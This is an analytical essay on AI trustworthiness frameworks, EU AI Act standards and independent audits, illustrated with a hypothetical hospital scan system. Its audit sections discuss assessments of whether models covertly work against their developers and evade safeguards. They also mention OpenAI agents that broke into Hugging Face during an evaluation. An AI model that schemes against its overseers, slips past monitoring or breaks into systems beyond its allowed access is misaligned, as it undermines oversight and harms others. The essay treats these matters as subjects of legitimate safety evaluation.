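Systems A and B tie on a simple average. System A ranks higher if accuracy counts twice, and System B ranks higher if the lowest score decides. Ranking by the lowest score seems to fit NIST's remark that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics. But the assessor then has to know that a 4 for explainability is worse than an 8 for privacy, and nobody has defined what either score means.

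Buyers can avoid much of this difficulty by setting a minimum standard for each requirement instead of adding up scores. The hospital might require a miss rate of at most 1%, scans that never leave its servers, and a visible mark on the part of the image that led to an urgent ranking. It could then choose among the systems that meet all three standards. Someone still has to set the standards, and NIST asks for such choices to be transparent and justifiable.

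The technical account has a similar conflict, between misses and false alarms, that measurement alone can't settle. The criticism is therefore a strong objection to summing up trustworthiness in one score, but a much weaker one to using the frameworks as a list of questions.

### Trustworthiness and acceptable risk

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that when the EU wrote the idea of trustworthy AI into law, it conflated trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. They reviewed research on trust in AI in the public sector and concluded that the EU had adopted too simple an idea of trust. They think it is uncertain whether the Act can create public trust, and that people may trust AI systems more or less than the systems deserve.

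A risk can be acceptable even when the drug or system that carries it is unreliable. A dying patient may reasonably accept an experimental drug that will probably fail, because the alternatives are worse. Similarly, a regulator might accept a system that misses 3% of urgent bedside scans if bedside patients would wait even longer without it. A patient who hears that the system is "trustworthy" would probably expect it to miss fewer.

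Acceptability also depends on who accepts the risk. A regulator's approval doesn't show that the patients whose scans the system misranks were asked about that risk or agreed to it.

The EU has good reason to base its rule on acceptable risk. A regulator has to decide which products may be sold, and it can judge whether a risk is acceptable, but no law could wait until every patient had good grounds for trust. That doesn't justify calling approved systems "trustworthy". A hospital should read regulatory approval as a judgement that the remaining risk is tolerable under stated conditions, and ask separately how often the system fails and for whom.

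### Compliance and moral relationships

*Beyond Abstract Compliance*, published in January 2026, presents trustworthiness as a relation that people experience in their dealings with the world, rather than something a system gains by meeting legal, ethical and technical standards. For instance, an explanation of a model's output may satisfy a regulator but mean nothing to the people affected by that output. Companies can also adopt principles to look ethical without changing how they behave, a practice known as ethics washing.

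People may have good reason to distrust a system that complies with every rule. Suppose a hospital has a history of dismissing the symptoms of patients from one community. A certificate for its scan software would not address those patients' reason for distrusting the hospital. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* regards such mistrust as a legitimate response to injustice, so trying to talk the patients out of it would be a mistake.

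The proposed alternative draws on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others. Developers would work with communities over a long period and record whom they consulted and how they used those people's values. They would follow four principles: communitarianism, respect for others, integrity, and publicity about the design.

The European guidelines already ask developers to involve affected people throughout a system's life, so the contrast is less sharp than it appears. In practice, though, these people seem to have little influence. Papakonstantinou and colleagues examined several instruments and found that the populations most affected by AI had the least voice in them. They rated only UNESCO's instrument, which includes a participatory impact assessment, "strong" for legitimacy.

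A community can be wrong about which systems deserve its trust, so the claim that trustworthiness is something people experience goes too far. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* trusted a navigation system that led them aground. A hospital could consult its patients carefully and still install software that misses 8% of urgent cases.

The objection is still partly right, because complying with a standard does not oblige anyone to trust a system, and consultation can reveal failures that the standard omits. Patients might point out, for example, that nobody tells them when the system has put their scan in the slow queue.

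### Process and outcomes

In a report published by the Digital Trust Council in July 2026, Papakonstantinou and colleagues object that the frameworks reward process over outcomes. They distinguish responsible AI, which concerns what an organisation does internally, from trustworthy AI, which requires independent evidence of good results in the real world. Internal arrangements can also disappear without outsiders noticing. For example, Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team, and Microsoft eliminated its Ethics & Society division.

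The Council's report also describes how minimum requirements become the most that companies do. Once a company has met them, nothing in the frameworks gives it a reason to show that its product does any good. The report proposes certification based on outcomes as a remedy. Its scores for the ten instruments need independent confirmation, because the report argues for certification and the scores are based on published documents. The gap it describes is still easy to see in the requirements themselves.

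The hospital could measure outcomes by assigning patients at random to the ranked queue or the ordinary one. Suppose urgent patients wait 60 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 40 minutes, and the hospital hopes the system will cut the average wait by ten minutes. It would need about 250 urgent patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-minute reduction at the usual 5% significance level. That number is manageable and comparable to the 299 urgent cases needed to support the vendor's 1% figure.

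Showing that the system saves lives would be much harder. If 5% of urgent patients die and the system reduces this to 4%, the hospital would need about 6,700 urgent patients in each group to detect the difference. Most hospitals would have to measure only the shorter wait and rely on medical research for the link between prompt treatment and survival.

Outcomes also depend on the hospital as well as the product, so a vendor could get more impressive results by running its trials only in hospitals with plenty of radiologists. A certifier would have to state where the benefit was measured, just as a tester has to state which scans were used.

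Evidence about process is still needed for failures too rare to show up in a trial, such as a fault in the queue software that loses an urgent scan once in ten years. The hospital would learn more about these by asking how the vendor investigates faults, who can halt an update and whether anyone has ever halted one. It can directly measure common failures, such as a high miss rate, and has little reason to accept a description of the vendor's process instead.

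## What standards contribute to trust

The vendor may also tell the hospital that it conforms to a standard, which is an agreed document that states requirements, methods or definitions. Standards are usually narrower than frameworks for trustworthy AI and more exact about what someone has to do. The hospital can draw different conclusions from the vendor's claim depending on whether the standard defines terms, describes how to run a test, sets a result that a product must reach or specifies how a company must work.

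### What a claim of conformity means

Terminology standards, such as ISO/IEC 22989 for AI, define what words mean. If the vendor conforms to this standard, the hospital can conclude only that they both mean the same thing by the same word. That can still matter a great deal. For example, an agreed list of the findings that make a chest scan urgent would settle what the vendor's 1% is a percentage of.

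Measurement standards specify how to run a test, including which cases belong in it and who decides the right answers. Suppose the scan system misses five of 900 scans with obvious urgent findings and 15 of 100 with faint ones. Its miss rate is 2%, but a vendor that left out the faint ones could report 0.6%. If the vendor conforms to a standard that requires both kinds, the hospital has reason to believe that the figure came from the agreed method and can compare it with other vendors' figures. The figure may still be bad, because a vendor that correctly measures a miss rate of 8% also conforms.

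Performance standards set a result that a product must reach. A fire door with a 30-minute rating must hold back a fire for 30 minutes in a prescribed test, so a buyer can reasonably believe that a door of that design passed. The hospital would most like a claim of this kind, but AI standards offer few. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) observes that international documents on testing robustness and assessing bias introduce expectations about performance but often do not give precise numbers.

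Management standards describe how an organisation should work. If the vendor conforms to one, the hospital can reasonably believe that the vendor has certain procedures and follows them. As Schiff explains, procedures are easier to verify than outcomes, but companies can follow procedures superficially. Outcome standards let companies choose their own methods, but such standards can be hard to audit and easy to game.

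The hospital should also check whether the document contains any requirements. NTIA's *Role of Standards* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, explains that requirements use the word "shall", while guidelines mostly use "should" or "may". ISO/IEC 23894, on managing AI risk, is guidance and describes what top management should consider, so the hospital would have trouble disproving a vendor's claim to follow it.

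### ISO/IEC 42001 and the certified company

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management standard for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. It requires an organisation to write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and decide how to handle those risks. The organisation must also keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists possible controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out.

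ISO writes standards but leaves certification to companies such as BSI. Those companies work under rules that include ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for certifiers. The certifier reads the vendor's documents, interviews staff and samples records. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

This certification doesn't establish how a model behaves, mainly because the company sets its own objectives. Suppose the vendor aims to miss at most 1% of urgent cases and a competitor aims to miss at most 10%. Both can document their targets, test against them, act on the results and obtain the same certificate. The certifier checks a sample of records rather than scans. The certificate may also cover only one office or product line and exclude the team that built the scan system, and the vendor may update the model a dozen times during the three years the certificate is valid.

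The certificate gives the hospital evidence about how the vendor manages the system, which a test of the model can't provide. A certified vendor should have someone who records complaints, investigates faults and approves changes, which helps if a later update makes the system worse. The hospital could ask to see the certificate's scope and the vendor's latest monitoring results. The certificate is worth very little if the vendor can't produce those results.

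### From risk class to CE mark

In the European Union, standards also have legal effects. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, bans some practices, places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, requires transparency about certain others and leaves the rest largely unregulated. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside assessment under EU product law.

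The scan system would almost certainly take the product route, since software that informs diagnosis generally counts as a medical device and needs such an assessment. Having a radiologist eventually read every scan wouldn't exempt the system. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that, under the draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, human involvement doesn't change a system's risk class.

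A high-risk system must meet the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The Act states these in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission requests a standard, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC draft it. The Commission then assesses the standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*.

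Publication of the reference creates a presumption of conformity. A vendor that follows the standard doesn't have to show separately that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. Vendors may comply another way, but then they have to show that they meet the requirements. The law firm CMS notes that the presumption comes from meeting a standard's mandatory clauses and extends only to the legal requirements mapped in one of the standard's annexes. The hospital should therefore ask which articles of the Act a vendor's standard covers, since a presumption of conformity with the record-keeping requirements doesn't extend to accuracy.

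The last step before sale is conformity assessment. The provider carries out this assessment itself for most systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, especially where the provider hasn't applied harmonised standards in full. Products follow the procedure in their own sector's law, so the scan vendor needs an authorised outside assessor, known as a notified body. The vendor then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product.

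Assessment by a notified body gives a hospital more assurance than a manufacturer's self-assessment. But notified bodies mostly review the manufacturer's evidence and don't repeat its trials, so the CE mark doesn't replace a trial on the hospital's own patients.

### One standard finished, the rest late

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards are late and that only one, EN 18286:2026, had appeared by then. Drafts of that standard were labelled prEN 18286, where "pr" marks a provisional text.

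| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI by April 2025 |
| June 2025 | The Commission extends the deadline to August 2025, which CEN and CENELEC also miss |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI, which postpones the high-risk rules, enters into force |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 begins to give a presumption of conformity |
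| 2 December 2027 | The rules start to apply to systems that are high-risk because of their use |
| 2 August 2028 | The rules start to apply to high-risk AI in products, including medical devices |

EN 18286 changes rather little for the hospital, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that the standard "changes everything". It covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires of providers, including procedures for design, data, testing and monitoring after sale. The law presumes that a vendor following the standard manages quality as required, but not that the vendor's product is accurate enough.

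An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't give even that presumption. The European Commission judged the international standard unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and the purpose of its management system differed too much from the Act's. ISO's management standards define risk broadly as the effect of uncertainty, which can include a lost contract. The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, such as harm to the patient with the collapsed lung.

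The other standards were still in development in October 2026. A draft on risk management, prEN 18228, had gone out for comment in May. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, such as the one that might power the scan system's chat window. It directs the makers of these models to a code of practice, but following the code gives them no presumption of conformity.

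The Omnibus's recitals give the delayed standards as one reason for the postponement. But legislators chose fixed dates, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the duties will therefore apply even if the standards are late again. It also explains that a high-risk system already on the market before its date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, though a separate rule applies to systems meant for public authorities. A private hospital that buys the scan system in 2027 might therefore use it for years without the Act's high-risk rules applying, although medical device law would still apply.

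### Where measurement stops

Critics object that standards turn contested values into technical thresholds, making a political choice look like an engineering decision. Suppose a committee wants to require that the scan system be fair to older and younger patients, and that 1,000 of 10,000 scans of older patients are urgent, compared with 200 of 10,000 scans of younger patients. The committee could require equal error rates in the two groups, or it could require that an "urgent" mark be equally likely to be correct in both, so that radiologists can give it the same weight for any patient.

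If a share p of scans is urgent, the system misses a share m of those, and it wrongly marks a share f of the others, then the share of its "urgent" marks that are correct is:

p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

With a miss rate of 1% and a false-alarm rate of 10% in both groups, 52% of the marked scans are urgent for older patients and 17% for younger ones. The shares differ because a smaller proportion of younger patients' scans are urgent, so false alarms make up more of their marks. The vendor could make the marks equally reliable by requiring stronger signs of trouble before marking a younger patient's scan. The last column shows a plausible result of this change.

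| | Older patients | Younger patients, equal error rates | Younger patients, equally reliable marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent scans | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Urgent scans missed | 10 (1%) | 2 (1%) | 14 (7%) |
| False alarms | 900 (10%) | 980 (10%) | 169 (1.7%) |
| "Urgent" marks that are correct | 52% | 17% | 52% |

Requiring marks to be equally reliable for both groups puts 12 more urgent younger patients in the slow queue, but it also takes 811 false alarms out of the fast queue, which shortens the wait for every urgent patient the system finds. Which rule is fairer can't be settled by more testing, and the choice is hard to engineer away. When urgent cases are more common in one group, no system that finds some of them and raises false alarms can have the same miss rate, false-alarm rate and reliability of marks for both groups.

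A committee that settled on equal miss rates would still have to decide how large a gap to tolerate. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told NTIA that a standard for auditing bias may have to state how much variation across race or gender is allowed.

In practice, AI standards committees often avoid such decisions. NTIA found that standards bodies hesitate to settle disputes about values and may not be equipped to, so they publish ways to measure risk without stating how much risk is acceptable. It warns that the public therefore can't assume a company that follows the standards has managed its risks acceptably. The AI Act leaves a similar gap. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without specifying that level, and requires providers to declare the accuracy they achieve.

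The critics are right that a threshold contains a value judgement, but if no threshold is set, the vendor makes that judgement when choosing how sensitive the product should be, and the hospital may never hear about it. Patients can at least object to a published threshold. Technical committees should decide how to measure misses and false alarms, and lawmakers, regulators or hospitals that answer to patients should decide how many are tolerable.

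### Who writes the standards

Schiff worries that when legislators leave the details to standards bodies, responsibility moves from people who answer to the public to organisations that are relatively opaque and sometimes captured by the interests they deal with. JTC 21, the European standards committee on AI, is a good test of this worry because its drafts can acquire legal effect.

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It said that a few large companies dominate this work. The European Commission replied in February 2026 that a survey of the committee's working groups had found that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It added that industry's central role was reasonable because the work needs technical expertise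 and companies are the main users of the standards.

A headcount is weak evidence of influence because it doesn't show who drafts the text or who can afford to attend meetings for years. The Commission concedes in its reply that groups representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment still struggle with the length and cost of the process, even with EU grants. The consumer group ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year for its standards work on all subjects, including AI. These groups do have some power, though. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that hosted the draft of EN 18286.

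The Commission's defence of industry expertise is convincing for measurement methods, since engineers know which tests work, but much less so for thresholds. Knowing how to build a system that reads medical scans gives nobody special authority to decide how many sick patients it may miss.

Outsiders can't easily check either side's account. The committee's online platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert, but not who employs them, and the Commission said it held no official statistics on the interests represented. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that the public interest requires disclosure of finished harmonised standards, but it hasn't decided whether minutes and lists of participants must be disclosed too. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman announced that it had asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (*Commission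 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request is modest, since disclosing experts' employers would let the public judge the complaint without giving anyone a veto over the drafts.

Cost also keeps people from reading standards. NTIA calculated that buying the international standards people cited in its consultation would cost over $1,700. A hospital can pay that, but a patient who wants to know what an AI vendor's certificate means probably won't spend that much.

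### Too many standards, or too few

Schiff analysed more than 500 AI standards from different bodies and fields and found that they often overlap, which leaves organisations unsure which ones to follow. Governments, companies and professional bodies all have reasons to want their own rules to prevail, so each has an incentive to write more. Most of the standards are voluntary, and consensus is so slow to build that it is hard to keep them up to date with the technology.

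Having many AI standards is a problem when they overlap. Standards on fairness or risk management often cover the same ground in different ways, so a vendor can choose among them. Laptops work with many standards, and Schiff cites research that identified over 250 technical standards in a single one. Most of those cover different parts, such as the screen connector or the wireless signal, and have to fit together.

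Passing a voluntary scheme is weaker evidence of quality when the vendor can choose which results to report. Suppose a mediocre scan system has a 20% chance of passing each of ten schemes, and the results are independent. If the vendor tries all ten, the chance of passing at least one is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89%. Results from real schemes would be correlated, which lowers the figure, but a hospital should still ask which schemes the vendor tried and failed.

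Defenders of standards reply that imperfect common criteria are better than none. Several organisations made similar arguments to NTIA. BSA, a software industry group, argued that without common standards, audit quality will vary because auditors measure against different benchmarks. The accounting firm PwC said that the word "audit" alone doesn't convey how much work the auditor did or how much assurance the result provides. Both have a commercial interest, but the reasoning holds. If one vendor counts faint findings and another leaves them out, the hospital can learn almost nothing from their miss rates about which system to buy.

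The reply is stronger for shared methods than for shared thresholds. If an agreed test contains too few bedside scans, every vendor's figure will probably be too flattering, and some vendors may tune their systems to the test. But the hospital can read the method, see what is missing and run its own trial at the bedside. If the standard instead sets a limit of 5% misses, a purchasing committee that looks only for the word "conforms" will treat a system that misses 4% like one that misses 1%, and the better vendor will gain nothing from its lower miss rate. Unless the standard also requires vendors to publish the measured rate, the hospital could learn less from the certificate than from a brochure that reports the rate accurately.

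## What independent audits contribute to trust

A vendor can claim in its brochure that its product "misses at most 1% of urgent cases" or "conforms to the standard" whether or not either claim is true. The hospital can test the first claim itself, but it can't see how the vendor builds and updates the product, so it has reason to want an independent auditor to inspect that work and report back. The hospital then has to decide how far to believe the report.

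### What makes a check an audit

An audit is a structured check of claims or practices against stated criteria that produces a conclusion others can use. For the scan system, the claim is the 1% miss rate. The criteria specify which findings count as urgent, who decides the correct diagnosis and how confident the auditor must be before accepting the claim. The evidence might include diagnosed scans, the vendor's test records and interviews with its engineers. The auditor must be competent and have no stake in the result. The conclusion should state which version of the system it covers and under what conditions it holds.

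*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses a system or the organisation that runs it. An audit can include both. For example, an auditor might count the misses in 1,000 urgent scans to verify a vendor's claim about how many its system misses, and also evaluate how the vendor handles complaints.

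Benchmarks, red-team exercises and self-assessments can all give an auditor evidence, but none of them is an audit. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A score of 94% on a public collection of chest scans does not show whether the system is good enough for a particular hospital, because nobody has compared the score with a claim about that hospital's patients. In a red-team exercise, people try to make a system fail, for example by giving it scans on which a pacemaker hides part of the lung. One failure refutes a claim that the system never fails in that way, but finding none means little unless the reader knows how hard the team tried.

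A company can assess its own product as thoroughly as an outside auditor could, and may know it better, but it also chooses what to examine and how much doubt to admit. In a risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models automating research and development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of the company's autonomy tests, so the case rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Although Anthropic's claim could still have been true, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support it, partly because of the survey's small sample and the way it framed its questions.

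### How much a passed audit is worth

Suppose the hospital starts out 70% confident in the vendor's claim. It can picture 1,000 similar vendors, 700 with true claims and 300 with false ones. A strict auditor passes 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so 665 vendors with true claims pass, along with 60 whose claims are false. If the hospital's vendor passes, it is one of these 725, and the chance that its claim is true is 665 out of 725, or about 92%. The same calculation in the form of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, is:

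P(true | pass) = (0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.20) ≈ 0.92

A lax auditor also passes 95% of true claims but passes 70% of false ones, so 210 vendors with false claims pass and the hospital's confidence rises only to 76%.

| | Strict auditor | Lax auditor |
|---|---|---|
| True claims that pass | 95% | 95% |
| False claims that pass | 20% | 70% |
| Hospital's confidence before the audit | 70% | 70% |
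| Confidence after a pass | 92% | 76% |
| Confidence after a fail | 13% | 28% |

Both auditors treat vendors with true claims the same way, so those vendors have no reason to complain about the lax auditor, and the two certificates may look identical. The hospital needs to know how often an auditor passes bad products, which is hard to find out. Even if an auditor caught all of ten products known to be bad, that record would rule out only a false-pass rate above about 26%, by the reasoning used earlier for miss rates. Few AI auditors can cite even ten such cases.

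The table also leaves out any effect the audit has on vendors' behavior. Brundage and colleagues expect companies to invest in safeguards earlier if they anticipate an independent review, and report that government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems that developers fixed before release. If the prospect of a strict audit led 100 of the 300 vendors with false claims to repair their products, a pass would justify 95% confidence instead of 92%. An audit can therefore improve products as well as the evidence about them, but only if vendors believe they might fail.

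### Four levels of assurance

Auditors can pass false claims because they lack skill or because they must take much of what the company tells them on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit know how much its auditors took on trust. The levels apply to frontier developers, companies whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best.

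| Level | How auditors work | What they can assess | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | They rely heavily on information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline |
| AAL-2 | They see more non-public information and depend less on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
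| AAL-3 | They take still fewer assumptions for granted | The full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | They check enough directly to rule out significant deception | The same range, even if the company is trying to deceive them | Not yet feasible |

The scan vendor is a simpler example than a frontier developer. In an audit like AAL-1, the auditor would test the version the vendor supplied and read the documents it chose, assuming both were genuine. In one closer to AAL-2, the auditor would also interview engineers and compare the vendor's statements with its training records. The auditor would need an AAL-4 audit to rule out false records prepared for the visit.

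The difference matters because claims can be false through error or deceit. Suppose that of the 300 false claims, 200 are honest mistakes and 100 are deliberate. An auditor who relies on the vendor's records might catch 190 of the mistakes but only ten of the deceptions. The hospital can then be 87% confident in a claim that passes, but 90 of the 100 false claims that pass are deliberate. A low-level audit is therefore useful where the main worry is carelessness, but it offers poor protection against a company that would lie.

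Auditors need more access to provide more assurance. Brundage and colleagues list what they might need, depending on the level sought: the inner workings of models, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. To protect secrets, some auditors might read sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or an AI system might summarise material too sensitive for any outsider to see. Somebody would then also have to check that the AI's summary was fair.

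They also want audit findings to expire when their assumptions no longer hold. A pass for one version of the scan system would last only until the next significant update. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as governance, return after major releases or serious incidents, and leave fast-changing settings to automated monitoring.

Several of the people who wrote the AAL scheme work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would gain from more demand for audits. Their support is therefore weak evidence that the scheme is useful. Nobody has yet shown that an AAL-2 audit catches more false claims than an AAL-1 audit. The levels are still useful as labels, because a reader who sees "AAL-1" knows to ask what would follow if the company's information were wrong.

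### Why audit the company as well as the model

Suppose an auditor confirms that the scan model misses 0.5% of urgent cases, but the vendor allows any engineer to send an untested update to every hospital overnight. A test of the model alone would not reveal this danger. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to examine one part in isolation and draw a conclusion about the whole. They think risk comes from the interaction of software, computing hardware and governance.

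AI systems can also cause harm before they are released. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in OpenAI's own evaluation, so an audit of released products alone would not have covered them. METR had already reached a similar view, and its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI for each company as a whole instead of one model at a time.

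Audits of organisations may drift into audits of paperwork, which can be in good order even when the product is bad. Brundage and colleagues also worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". They argue that tests of models are insufficient, but such tests may still be necessary. An auditor who read the vendor's update policy but never counted missed scans would make the opposite abstraction error to one who tested only the model.

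The scan system's chat window raises a further difficulty, because the vendor probably built it on another company's general-purpose model. Brundage and colleagues consider an audit of a company that builds on such a model fully credible only if someone has audited the model too. The hospital would need audits of both the vendor and the model's developer, because an audit of the developer can't show whether the chat window gives radiologists sensible answers about chest scans.

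### Boards that set standards for auditors

If hospitals can't tell strict auditors from lax ones, another body may need to do it. David Manheim and colleagues, in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2025), argue that writing more standards for AI audits is insufficient and can do harm, because inconsistent standards multiply and companies ignore them. They propose a standing board that would develop audit methods and revise them as the technology changes. They draw on accounting, aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, where lasting institutions maintain the rules for checking. They also want auditors to examine the whole development process as well as the finished system.

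Brundage and colleagues similarly propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the PCAOB, the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Government would give final approval to the new body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

A board could give each auditor 100 systems with planted faults and publish how many the auditor passed, which no single hospital can afford to do. An auditor that passed 20 would be close to the strict auditor in the table, and one that passed 70 would match the lax one. Publishing these results would answer the objection that a board merely adds another guardian for people to trust, because hospitals could judge auditors by measured results. A board that only wrote rules and inspected files would answer that objection much less well.

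The proposal has two serious difficulties. First, the people who understand frontier AI well enough to serve on such a board mostly work for the companies or the auditors, so the board would need members from outside the industry who could overrule those from inside it. Second, nobody yet knows how to carry out an AAL-3 audit, so official methods could discourage better ones. Manheim and colleagues prefer a board to a fixed document, which is a sensible response to the second difficulty because a board can revise its methods.

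### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, two leading developers began to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its internal systems or staff. Developers had worked with outside evaluators before. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* described METR's early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots and called for formal arrangements with commitments on access.

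Anthropic promised such access in September, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see the information and share their evidence and conclusions with the public.

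Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question these in public without revealing what they cover.

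Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the third. Evaluators in the second tier see less than METR but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the first tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that review.

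A company's power to block publication of an audit matters most when no result appears, because outsiders can't tell whether the company failed the audit or never had one. Suppose half of all scan vendors hire the strict auditor, whether or not their claims are true, and publish the result only if they pass. If a hospital hears nothing from a vendor, its confidence in the vendor's claims should fall only from 70% to about 58%. If the hospital knew that an audit had taken place, its confidence should fall to 13%. Announcing an audit before the result is known, as Anthropic did with SecureBio's, therefore limits how much a company can gain by suppressing the result. The company can still withhold approval of the report until the evaluator softens it.

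The terms resulted from a dispute. Reuters, in a story carried by CNA, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Experts also worried about independence, since the companies choose their own evaluators.

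Another objection is that six people are too few to audit a frontier laboratory. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs made this argument in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and said that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

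Krell is right that six people can't read everything, but auditors of large organisations rarely read everything either. If METR's team drew 299 safety decisions at random and found that Anthropic had followed its rules in all of them, it could rule out a violation rate above 1% with 95% confidence, however many decisions Anthropic had made. The evaluators have to draw the sample themselves, from a complete list of decisions. Sampling would still probably miss a single grave incident that someone had kept out of the records. To learn of such an incident, evaluators depend on staff willing to talk to them.

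### OpenAI's narrower agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the work, the assessors may see model versions saved during training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and may talk to the researchers responsible. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge by AI companies that includes independent assessment.

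The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collected the terms that OpenAI and the assessors published:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
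| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027; no public results on models used only internally |

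Apollo's agreement is closest to the definition of an audit because it starts from four claims, any of which Apollo could find to be false. OpenAI claims that training gave its models no incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that safeguards could detect the reasoning behind it. Goodfire's work resembles consulting, since its main readers will be the people whose models it examines. It may well make the models safer, but it gives outsiders less evidence for judging them.

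Apollo also works under tight limits. It can examine only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If another employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

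If an OpenAI engineer mentions over lunch that a team threw away an awkward test result, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule is reasonable because gossip is weak evidence and an auditor should check it. But it also gives OpenAI a say over findings that depend on the word of its staff. Apollo may still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions, which is valuable if Apollo does it.

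Critics compared the terms with Altman's promise of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Nathan Calvin, quoted by thezvi, called METR's part extremely narrow. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was smaller than METR had proposed. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the arrangement would make it easy for the company to hide whatever it wanted.

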